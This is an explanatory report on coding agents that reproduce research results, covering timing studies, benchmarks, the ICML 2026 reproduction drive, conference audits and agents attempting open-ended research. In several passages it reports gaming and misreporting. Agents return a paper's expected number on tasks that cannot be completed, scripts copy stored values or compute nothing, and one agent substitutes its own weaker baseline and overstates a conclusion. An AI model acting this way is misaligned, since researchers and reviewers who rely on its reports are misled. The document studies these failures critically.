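The agent was GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, at the "extra high" reasoning setting. It ran commands without asking for permission, but it had instructions to stop and consult the evaluator after two or three failed attempts to fix the same error. In the manual sessions, evaluators could search the web and read forums, but they couldn't use chatbots, coding assistants or search engines' AI summaries. Both kinds of session had a three-hour limit and ran in the same containers, with the same type of GPU for the machine learning papers.

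Some papers are harder than others and some people work faster, so the team estimated the effect with a regression that allows for both:

$$\log(\text{duration}) = \alpha + \beta M + \gamma_{\text{paper}} + \delta_{\text{evaluator}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $M$ is 1 for a manual session and 0 for an assisted one, $\gamma$ accounts for how long a given paper takes, and $\delta$ accounts for how slowly a given evaluator works. The estimate of $\beta$ was 0.7485, so manual sessions lasted $e^{0.7485} \approx 2.11$ times as long as assisted ones. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8 for this ratio.

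Five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit, and none of the assisted sessions did. The regression treats those five as if they had finished at three hours, so the real ratio is probably higher. However, people in the manual sessions had no AI help. Many researchers already paste error messages into a chatbot, and they could gain less from switching to an agent.

The study timed whole sessions rather than human effort. In 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, the agent did all the work once the evaluator had started the machine and given the agent the prompt, so the evaluator could in principle have done something else in the meantime. The saving in human effort may therefore be much larger than a factor of two, but the team didn't measure it.

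In the other six sessions, the evaluator had to help. In one, the agent worked out that training 40 models from scratch would take more than ten days and asked what to do. They settled on using the paper's saved models, which tests the paper's evaluation but not its training. In another, the agent used the settings in the repository until the evaluator told it to follow the paper's. In a third, which resembles the LinkBERT example, an R program kept crashing, and the agent tried several repairs before it proposed installing the older version of R that the README specifies. That worked, and the evaluator thought that reading the README more closely would have saved over half an hour.

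Evaluators said the agent was useful for setting up the environment in all 25 assisted sessions, for running the code in 23, and for finding fixes for outdated code in 7.

### Which machine learning results matched

A target counted as matched if at least one session, assisted or manual, got the published value within the tolerance.

| Paper | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *CheckList* | BERT's failure rate on one sentiment test, 98.4% | Matched |
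| *Semisupervised Neural Proto-Language Reconstruction* | Edit distance of reconstructed words, 1.0075 | Matched |
| *Improving Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Estimation* | One system significantly better than another | Matched |
| *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* | Accuracy on image scenes, 56.97% | Matched |
| *Fantastically Ordered Prompts* | Score of a small GPT-2 model, 63.8 | Matched |
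| *Informer* | Forecasting error, 0.577 | Matched |
| *DropMessage* | Accuracy on a citation network, 79.20% | Matched |
| *MultiWOZ* | Number of dialogues in the training data, 8,438 | Matched |
| *Latxa* | Score of a Basque language model on an exam, 30.26 | Different number |
| *Obfuscated Gradients* | Accuracy of one defence under attack, 0% | No result |

All ten social science targets matched too, including those from two papers that the Institute for Replication had rated less than perfectly reproducible. The problems in those papers may be in parts that the targets didn't cover.

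Eight out of ten is a good result for code that nobody had checked beforehand, but the targets require very different amounts of work. The MultiWOZ target is the size of a dataset, which an agent can count without training anything. The machine translation target is a yes-or-no answer. The Informer and DropMessage targets are closer to what most people mean by reproducing a machine learning paper.

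The tolerance was also generous in some cases. If the first run missed the published value, the evaluator or agent ran the code twice more and applied the prediction interval from CORE-Bench, which is very wide with only three runs. Three assisted sessions and four manual ones matched the published value only under this procedure.

| Outcome | Assisted sessions | Manual sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 15 | 11 |
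| Within the interval | 3 | 4 |
| Failed | 7 | 10 |

Assisted sessions matched 18 times and manual ones 15 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five manual sessions failed only because of the time limit. Among sessions that ended before the limit, people working alone matched in 15 of 20, and people with the agent in 18 of 25. The agent shortened sessions, but there is no sign that it made a completed session more likely to match.

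At least three of the seven assisted failures were on papers that someone else reproduced. Latxa and Obfuscated Gradients can account for no more than four, because each paper had at most two assisted sessions.

### Why a faster session may not be a correct one

The team could compare results only with the number printed in the paper, which had not been verified. A careful session will end in a failure if the published code differs from the code used for the paper, and a session in which someone adjusts the arguments until the number fits will end in a match. The study also recorded a failure when an evaluator or agent found that the code for the target was missing, although that conclusion may be correct.

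The agent could also have copied the published number, because its prompt included the target and the evaluator gave it the paper. The prompt prohibited copying, and the team has published the session logs, so outsiders can check whether the agent did so.

The agent also resolved a larger share of its obstacles than people did, leaving two of the 114 mentioned earlier unresolved, compared with 11 of 60 for people. But a person wouldn't have had many of the agent's obstacles, such as a missing program for reading PDFs, or a slow installation that the agent mistook for a frozen one. These were easy to resolve, so they raise the agent's success rate. The counts also depend partly on GPT-5.4, the model under study, which helped to identify the obstacles in the logs.

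A better comparison uses the 39 cases in which the agent and a person met the same kind of obstacle on the same paper. The agent recovered more fully in 11, the person in six, and they did equally well in 22, so the agent's lead is much smaller on this comparison. In questionnaires that counted only substantial obstacles, the evaluators listed 30 in the assisted sessions and said that ten had needed a person.

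The study's most obvious weakness is that the five evaluators were also among its authors. They knew which condition they were in and may have expected the agent to help. This alone is unlikely to have doubled the length of the manual sessions, but it could have inflated the ratio. With five people and 20 papers, the team couldn't test whether the agent helps more in machine learning than in social science.

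The choice of papers also limits the result. Award-winning papers may have better code than most. The team also required public data, Python or R code, at most one GPU, and an expected computing time under 45 minutes. A paper that needs a week of training would give a different ratio, because neither a person nor an agent can shorten the training much. The study also did not measure what people learn about a method by struggling with its code, which is sometimes the reason for reproducing it.

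### Evidence from social science

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (June 2026) tested agents working without human help on 221 tasks from 54 papers. The researchers first ran the code themselves and kept only tasks whose results were identical in three runs, plus ten that nobody could complete because data or code was missing. They removed titles and authors' names from the materials and blocked web search.

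| Agent | Tasks correct | Papers with every task correct | Tasks with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.4% | 78.0% | 0% |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex | 62.1% | 35.8% | 17.8% |

The Codex result is surprising because the same model and scaffold came close to a perfect score on the corrected CORE-Bench. With the social science materials, Codex often stopped when R packages were missing or when file paths existed only on the author's computer. The two agents also had slightly different prompts, so the gap between them doesn't reflect ability alone.

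Removing titles and author names may also affect results. On CORE-Bench's 28 social science papers, Claude Code and Codex both got everything right when they could see the titles and authors. Without them, Claude Code fully solved 81.0% of the papers and Codex 69.0%. The researchers suspect that the agents had been retrieving answers they could link to a known paper. That's plausible, but removing this information could also have removed clues about how to run the code.

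The findings most useful for machine learning come from the ten impossible tasks. Given only the code and data, both agents recognised all ten as impossible. When the researchers also provided the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents sometimes reported the expected number from the paper. Accuracy across all tasks rose slightly, so the overall score didn't show this drop.

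A prompt that asked for analyses in line with the published results had a similar effect. Codex failed to give an answer on only 0.5% of tasks, down from 17.8%, so the prompt seems to have made it more persistent. But accuracy on the impossible tasks fell to 70.0% for Claude Code and 60.0% for Codex. Ten tasks is a small sample, even with three runs of each, but nothing about this mistake is specific to social science. Someone checking a machine learning paper could withhold its results table until the agent has submitted its own numbers. The drawback is that the agent may need settings that are in the paper but not in the repository.

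The high scores apply less well to machine learning repositories. Claude Code reproduced every Python-only paper, but there were only four. Most of the papers used R, and statistical analyses of survey data rarely involve the GPU drivers and compiled extensions that cause trouble in machine learning.

*REPRO-Bench* (2025) gives agents a harder task, judging whether a paper's main findings hold up when someone reruns and inspects the code. It includes 112 social science papers that already had published reproduction reports. The agent receives each paper with its code, data, and a list of its major findings, then scores it from 1 (irreproducible) to 4 (fully reproducible). Scores of 2 and 3 are for papers whose major findings reproduce despite some errors or inconsistencies.

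The best existing agent, CORE-Agent, chose the right score for 21.4% of the 112 papers, while random guessing would be expected to get 25%. The difference is four papers, so the agent did about as well as chance. *PaperRepro* (2026) reports 36.6% for REPRO-Agent, an extension of CORE-Agent that plans from a template and submits a default score if its assessment fails. Some of those default scores may have been right by luck.

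These agents are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. But the task would still differ from CORE-Bench's, because an agent can run every script correctly and still misjudge how serious a discrepancy is. Conference organisers who want a verdict on a paper need an agent that can both run the code and judge the discrepancies.

### Thousands of conference papers in 19 days

The largest attempt so far covered papers from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, organised it with AlphaXiv, a site for discussing papers. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. They produced 6,816 logbooks, which are public records of what an agent tried and found.

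An automated judge then assessed the results claim by claim:

- 51% of the papers had at least one verified claim.
- 266 papers, or 12%, had all their claims reproduced.
- 23% had at least one claim that an agent had falsified or contested.
- For 242 papers, independent teams reached conflicting results.

The 51% can't serve as a reproduction rate because a paper needed only one verified claim to count, and the organisers extracted 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper. The 12% isn't a clean rate either, since many of the remaining papers had inconclusive results because of missing materials or small-scale tests. Many papers also come without code, according to the instructions for agents in Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, so some agents must have implemented methods from the text instead of running a repository.

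The effort did find real errors. In one paper, the implemented loss function, the quantity a model minimises in training, didn't match the one in the theory. In another, padding tokens, which only fill out short inputs to a common length, distorted the evaluation. A reproduction that compared only the final numbers would probably have missed both. Authors confirmed several of the findings and began making corrections.

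Some of the accusations were wrong, though. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes one that the organisers withdrew because the reproduction had compared running times in different units. The competition also gave people a reason to look for failures by offering a $500 prize for the best falsification or negative result. Hugging Face had the organisers verify the winning entries, but thousands of other logbooks were checked only by the automated judge. Without a sample checked by hand, the judge's accuracy is unknown.

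### Agents in a conference's own checks

Dong and colleagues used agents more cautiously, at a conference called STAI-X 2026. It had accepted 36 papers, and a paper with unresolved problems in its code could not appear in the proceedings. The check worked as follows:

1. The authors filled in a checklist with a row for each table or figure, giving the command that produces it, the expected output and running time, and anything that outsiders couldn't reproduce.
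2. An agent using GPT-5.5 inspected the code and spent up to 30 minutes on each table or figure.
3. A second agent reviewed the evidence and decided whether the authors needed to explain or repair anything.
4. A person approved each request before the authors saw it.
5. The authors replied or revised their code, agents checked the changes, and a person decided whether to close the matter.

The agents obtained new output for only 48 of the 133 tables and figures, and even that count includes reduced versions of an experiment, such as a demonstration on part of the data. This share is far below the scores above 90% on CORE-Bench, but CORE-Bench includes only short-running code. For about half of the conference's tables and figures, a full run would have exceeded the available time or computing resources.

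Of the 85 checks that produced no output, 68 led to no requests to the authors, since long running times and private data aren't mistakes. Three of the 48 successful checks did lead to requests, because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper. A conference that rejected every paper whose code failed to run would therefore have blamed many authors unfairly and still missed some discrepancies.

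The audit raised 20 problems in ten papers. Fourteen involved missing code, nine of them in a single paper. All ten teams of authors updated their code, and the reviewers eventually closed every case. In six cases, however, the agent confirmed only that the missing code was now there, not that it reproduced the result. The agents were also sometimes wrong. In one paper, a reviewer dismissed an agent's complaint about a missing calculation after finding the calculation elsewhere in the repository.

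To see how much the checklist mattered, Dong and colleagues repeated the first audit on the ten papers, three times with completed checklists and three times with blank ones. The later runs used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents judged that authors needed to act in 71.8% of assessments with blank checklists and 58.1% with the authors' answers. Many of the extra requests were probably unnecessary, since the agents didn't know which limits the authors had already declared.

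The authors' answers could also cause an agent to miss a problem. In one checklist, the authors said to assemble a table from saved results, and all three agents that read it did so. An agent with a blank checklist traced the numbers to the code that had generated the data and found that the code used a different threshold from the paper's. Dong and colleagues also cite an experiment with an AI assistant that assessed authors' checklist answers for the NeurIPS conference. Rewriting the explanations in those answers led to more favorable assessments even though the papers hadn't changed. A conference that relies on such answers has to expect some authors to tailor them to the agent.

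Repeated audits with the same checklists didn't fully agree. The agents flagged 22, 25 and 21 of the 39 tables and figures for action. Without the human approval step, a paper's publication could depend partly on which run the conference used.

The study can't show how many problems the agents missed, since nobody independently checked all 36 papers. *ReproRepo* (2026) offers a way to estimate this for other papers by comparing agents' audits with 7,553 reproducibility problems that users had reported on GitHub, in the repositories of 1,149 papers from the machine learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. Popular repositories have far more of these reports, and many faults go unreported. An agent may therefore be right about a problem that no user has reported.

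In other areas of computer science, volunteers test the code behind accepted papers and award badges to papers that pass. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation*, tried to automate this for 60 sets of research materials from software engineering conferences. Agents agreed with the human decisions 10.55 to 28.34 percentage points more often when they had detailed criteria instead of the official badge policy.

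Agents that reproduce results need checks on their own work. In *Artisan* (Baek and Pradel, 2026), an agent writes a script to regenerate a paper's results, and the system tests whether the script calculates the numbers or copies values stored in the repository. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), which covers security papers, reports a change that left a program computing and printing nothing. It also raises the problem that submissions under peer review are confidential. A conference that sends unpublished code to a company's model needs the authors' consent or a model it can run itself.

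## What these results imply for automating research

CORE-Bench (Siegel et al.) presents reproduction partly as a step towards agents that do their own research. By 2024, some researchers were claiming that agents would soon automate most of science. The paper responds that agents would first have to reproduce existing results, which it considers easier than producing new ones.

In machine learning, new research depends fairly directly on reproducing earlier work. In most experimental work, someone who proposes a new method has to show that it beats older methods, or *baselines*, and that usually means running the older code on the same data. An agent that can't get a baseline to run has nothing to compare its own method with, unless it can copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper that used the same data and settings. A theoretical paper may need no baselines.

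An agent that can reproduce results may still fail at other parts of research. GPT-4o's score of 21.5% at the Hard level of CORE-Bench in 2024 was a good reason to doubt that it could do research unaided. A score near 100% removes that reason for doubt, but it is weak evidence that an agent can choose a good experiment or notice that an idea has failed, because every CORE-Bench task specifies the experiment.

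### A test on two unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kapoor and other members of the CORE-Bench team helped test whether agents can go beyond reproducing results and do open-ended research. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Those researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

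One question was whether researchers can break a language model's persona into separate traits and control each trait by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector for TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. The detector should warn when new data differ from the labelled examples in a way that makes the model less accurate, and it must do this without knowing the right answers for the new data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold, and had six days, $3,000 for model fees, rented GPUs and web access.

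The agents did the engineering, reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. In the TabPFN project, four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent fixed the fault itself. The only technical obstacle that needed a person was a bug in OpenClaw. Before the runs, nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't resolve.

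The authors rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work. He objected to the conclusion because the failure of a few signals doesn't show that all the others would fail.

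The only result Nguyen called respectable in his review was that the agent's detector beat two existing ones, Detectron and D3M, on synthetic data. But the agent had written its own version of D3M, although the original code is public. Nguyen asked why, and how that version compared with the original. If it was weaker, beating it means little. So an agent may not run a published baseline even when it can. CORE-Bench can't reveal this, because its prompts describe which code to run.

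The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It picked five traits by hand, such as "formal" and "cheerful", and measured them mainly by counting typical words. The reviewer, David Africa, called this potentially circular, because a model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words even if its behaviour hasn't changed more deeply. AI reviewers consulted during the projects had raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of money doesn't explain the results.

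This is a small study, and the reviewers weren't neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. No researcher attempted the questions under the same six-day limit. The original researchers took much longer and used far more GPU time, so a person might also have failed in six days, though perhaps without giving up on every approach on the first day.

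The team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found a real dataset, but it spent the $3,000 in just over two days and again produced underpowered experiments and no new method. The team couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The study is good evidence that the agents of mid-2026 could do the engineering for a research project but not the research itself, though later models may do better.

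### What laboratories report about their own research

Most research tasks are smaller than reproducing a whole paper, and AI companies have begun to publish self-reported figures on how their staff use agents for research work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announces that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the same post, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention over the preceding six months.

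An automatic classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. An intervention could be anything from a one-line correction to a change of plan, so the figure doesn't show how much work people still did. In the randomized study of reproduction, people had to help in only six of 25 assisted sessions. The tasks and models were different, but one likely reason for the gap is that an agent reproducing a paper is given the exact result it has to produce.

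OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. The agents wrote a lot of code and increasingly monitored training runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic reports a similar division in its analysis of Claude Code sessions, which covers coding in general: people make most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, but that these systems can't yet design and develop their own successors without people.

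These accounts fit the results of the two research projects, in which agents were much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them. They are weaker evidence of how much faster research has become. For example, the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also notes in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys of this kind.

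### How much time faster setup could save

Setup takes researchers' time, so automating it should speed up research. The size of the gain depends on how much of a project goes into setup. If setup takes up a share $p$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, while everything else stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

This formula is known as Amdahl's law. As an example, assume that setup takes 20% of a project. This share is an assumption, not a measurement. For $s$, the randomized study gives 2.11, which is only a rough stand-in because it compares whole reproduction sessions, and the people working alone had no AI help at all. The result is

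$$\frac{1}{0.8 + 0.2/2.11} \approx 1.12.$$

A 50-day project with ten days of setup would then take about 45 days. Even if setup took no time, the project would need the other 40 days, so the speed-up can't exceed 1.25. The table shows how much the speed-up depends on the share of project time assumed to go to setup.

| Share of the project spent on setup | Setup 2.11 times faster | Setup takes no time |
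|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.36 | 2.00 |

The share of research time spent on setup must vary widely. A researcher who keeps extending the same codebase may spend almost no time on setup, while one who compares a method with five other groups' code may spend weeks on it.

An agent that works unattended saves more of the researcher's time than 2.11 suggests, but this only moves the gain towards the right-hand column. The calculation also assumes that researchers would do the same project. If setup became quick, they might compare their method with six baselines instead of two, in which case the project would take just as long but its conclusions would be better supported.

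After the speed-up in the example, the rest of the work takes up 89% of the project instead of 80%. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck in its own research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, this has already happened at Anthropic, where the time people needed to review code became the limiting step as Claude wrote more of it.

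The small gain in the example comes from speeding up setup alone. AI could speed up research as a whole by much more, because agents also write code, run experiments and analyse results. If they made 80% of the work five times faster, the same formula would give an overall speed-up of about 2.8 times. METR makes a related criticism of a risk report by Anthropic, saying that its argument misses the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI automates all of it.

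### Clean starter code and real codebases

Many benchmarks of machine learning research give the agent code that already runs. *MLRC-BENCH* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses seven competitions from machine learning conferences, with the organisers' code rewritten into one standard layout. The agent receives a working environment, a simple baseline and the evaluation scripts. It can start an experiment with a single command, and it can edit only the folder that holds the method. The team left out some other competitions because their evaluation code or data was missing or didn't work.

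Zhang and colleagues did this to focus the test on developing methods. The objection to such benchmarks is that real research code is rarely as tidy as the code they provide, so a good score may overstate what an agent could achieve in an ordinary repository.

Recent setup results weaken this objection for some code. Suppose an agent solves half the tasks in a benchmark that supplies clean code. If it had to set up the code itself, and succeeded as often as CORE-Agent with GPT-4o did in 2024, roughly 37% of the time, its score might fall to about 19%. OpenAI's newer models in Codex CLI completed 93% of their repeated attempts on the corrected CORE-Bench, including setup. At that rate, the score would stay above 46%. This calculation assumes that success at setup and success at research are independent, which they probably aren't, but it shows why omitting setup mattered much more in 2024.

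This holds for public Python and R code that runs quickly on one machine and that someone has already shown to work. The objection still applies to repositories with components that a user must compile for a particular GPU, which is a common obstacle in ResearchEnvBench.

Clean starter code also saves the agent from having to work out where a new method belongs in someone else's code, a skill that has little to do with setup. An agent can run a training script without understanding it, so a high score on CORE-Bench is weak evidence of this skill. Other benchmarks test it more directly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* lists RExBench, in which agents add 12 extensions to published codebases, and AIRS-Bench, which has 20 research tasks without baseline code.

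The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested did badly even with clean code. The best one, which used a Gemini model from late 2024, closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry. GPT-4o closed 5.4% on its own and 3.5% when the researchers gave it ideas from top participants and published papers. These models are now old, so we can't use their scores to judge current agents. But the scores do show that setup wasn't the only obstacle at the time, since these agents had no setup to do.

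### Long training runs, clusters and private code

SUPER and CORE-Bench use only short runs, so an agent can recover quickly from a failed command. When training takes four days, a late failure can waste four days of computing, and a wrong setting that causes no error may go unnoticed until the end. The two six-day research projects came closer to these conditions, but their individual experiments were much shorter, and the persona agent's last one took nine hours on three GPUs. It remains untested whether an agent can manage a training run for several days, for example by noticing that it is going wrong or restarting it from the right saved model after a crash.

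Large models also train on clusters of machines that share one job. The agent has to request machines from a scheduler and make sure they can exchange data, and a fault in one machine can stop the whole job. SUPER, CORE-Bench and EnvBench give the agent a single machine or container, so their scores don't measure how well it handles any of this.

A company's private codebase poses a different challenge, because a model may never have seen the internal tools during training and some of the instructions may exist only in employees' heads. OpenAI reports that staff find agents very good at troubleshooting its internal research infrastructure. Several teams that held sessions to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. This suggests that agents can handle private code, at least when employees are there to step in. However, the evidence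 is anecdotal and comes from the companies themselves, and outsiders can't run the same test.

### Checking more papers

Siegel and colleagues also hoped that agents would let authors check their code before publication and help journal editors and conference organisers assess submissions. Agents could check much that reviewers currently don't. NeurIPS, for example, asks reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. If an agent halves the time a check takes, a reviewer can check about twice as many papers, and more if the agent works unattended.

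Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer who uses an agent may learn less about the paper than one who reproduces the result by hand. This matters most to a researcher who plans to build on the method. At a conference whose reviewers never run the code, using an agent would not reduce what they learn, and the greater risk is that the agent's undisclosed substitutions mislead them.

A successful reproducibility check also doesn't show that a paper is good. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* supplied their code and a script to rerun all their results, so their papers might well have passed such a check. Human reviewers rejected the papers because of hand-picked traits, synthetic data and a conclusion that didn't follow from the experiments, and rerunning the code would have revealed none of these faults. Agents also make papers easier to produce. If submissions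 grow by the same proportion as the number of papers reviewers can check, the share that gets checked will stay the same.
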